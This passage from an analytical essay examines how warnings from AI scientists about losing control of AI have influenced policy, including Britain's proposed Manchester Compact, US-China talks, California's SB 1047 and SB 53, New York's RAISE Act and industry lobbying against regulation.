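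- **Britain.** On November 30 Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, according to the prime minister's office in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Burnham wants an international agreement, the Manchester Compact, during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. The campaign group ControlAI had already persuaded more than 100 members of Parliament and the House of Lords to support binding rules, so campaigners probably helped prepare the ground. But Burnham put international principles ahead of a British AI bill, which would have come closer to what they wanted.
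- **The United States and China.** In September the two governments announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue* (2026). In November Trump said that he and President Xi agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, as Thorbecke (2026) reports in *The AI arms race has a new front*. Incidents and rivalry between the two countries are better explanations for these talks than the campaign statements, though scientists had helped make loss of control a subject that leaders discuss.

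Neither has yet produced a binding rule.

### How the seven conditions apply to AI

Officials' demand for guidance has clearly grown. Armitage (2026) observes in *AI for dummies (like me)* that people had warned about powerful AI for over 25 years, but that these warnings entered mainstream debate only in recent weeks. California's demand for advice from an expert group led to a law. But governments also wanted advice in 2023, when Britain held the first international AI safety summit, and they mostly adopted voluntary commitments. Greater demand led to attention more reliably than it led to binding rules.

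AI scientists have better access to policymakers than most campaigners do. Bengio leads an international scientific report on AI safety that governments commissioned after the 2023 summit, and Hinton has advised politicians in several countries. Groups that sponsored SB 1047 and SB 53 worked directly with Wiener. But the companies also have access, and far more money. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 even though he had heard from its supporters. Access seems to have been necessary for the state laws, but it did not let either side control the result.

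The profession is much less united than its statements suggest. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the median respondent put the chance of extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment at 5%, and more than a third put the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction at 10% or more. Most still thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones. Hinton and Bengio supported SB 1047, while Li and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, opposed it. SB 53 passed after a panel co-led by Li found measures that both camps could accept. This is some of the best evidence that a united profession has more influence on AI policy, but the panel reached agreement partly by recommending less than SB 1047 would have required.

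It is harder to show that these coalitions are disinterested, because several people who warn about AI also sell it. Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same* reports criticism that the 2023 extinction statement was hype and that AI was already causing harm through biased algorithms, exploited labour and energy use. Some critics also suspect that companies want rules that only large firms can afford. OpenAI's actions fit self-interest fairly well. In May 2023 its chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the Senate for a federal agency to license powerful AI. A year later the company opposed SB 1047, which would have placed duties on large developers and mostly spared small ones.

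The objection is much weaker against people with no company to promote. Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the risks. The later statements also asked for measures that would hurt AI companies. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all signed the one-sentence statement in 2023, but they did not sign the 2025 call for a prohibition. Anthropic's support for SB 53 is ambiguous evidence, since the law made the company's rivals publish safety plans much like its own. A warning can be true even if the person giving it profits from it, so critics still need to answer the technical arguments.

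A specific remedy seems to have helped in California, where legislators could adopt the expert group's recommendations almost as written. The extinction sentence and the physicians' sentence contain no measures for officials to adopt. But a specific remedy was not enough for SB 1047, and every leading laboratory ignored the fairly specific request in the 2023 pause letter. Some researchers have drafted an international agreement to prevent superintelligence, but no government has adopted it, so having a text ready does not overcome disagreement about whether to stop.

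Opposition probably explains more of the difference between SB 1047 and SB 53 than specificity does. Companies fought SB 1047, which could have stopped them from releasing a model, and mostly accepted SB 53, which required disclosure. In August 2025 investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million to oppose strict AI regulation, and it later targeted Bores's campaign for Congress. Governments also worry about falling behind other countries. In November 2026 Trump accepted the idea of guardrails as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, Reuters reported in *Trump says AI risks can be managed*. The best evidence against the condition is that New York passed the RAISE Act despite this opposition, although Hochul weakened it first.

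AI researchers only partly control implementation. They carry out safety tests, and regulators may depend on them to learn about dangerous results. But SB 53 lets each company write its own safety plan, which gives more control to executives than to the profession. AI researchers have no licence to lose if they ignore ACM's principles, and no association can order them to stop work. Doctors have even less control, since companies do not need them to train a model. Doctors could refuse to use an unsafe system in their own hospitals, but that would do little to stop a laboratory from building a more powerful one.
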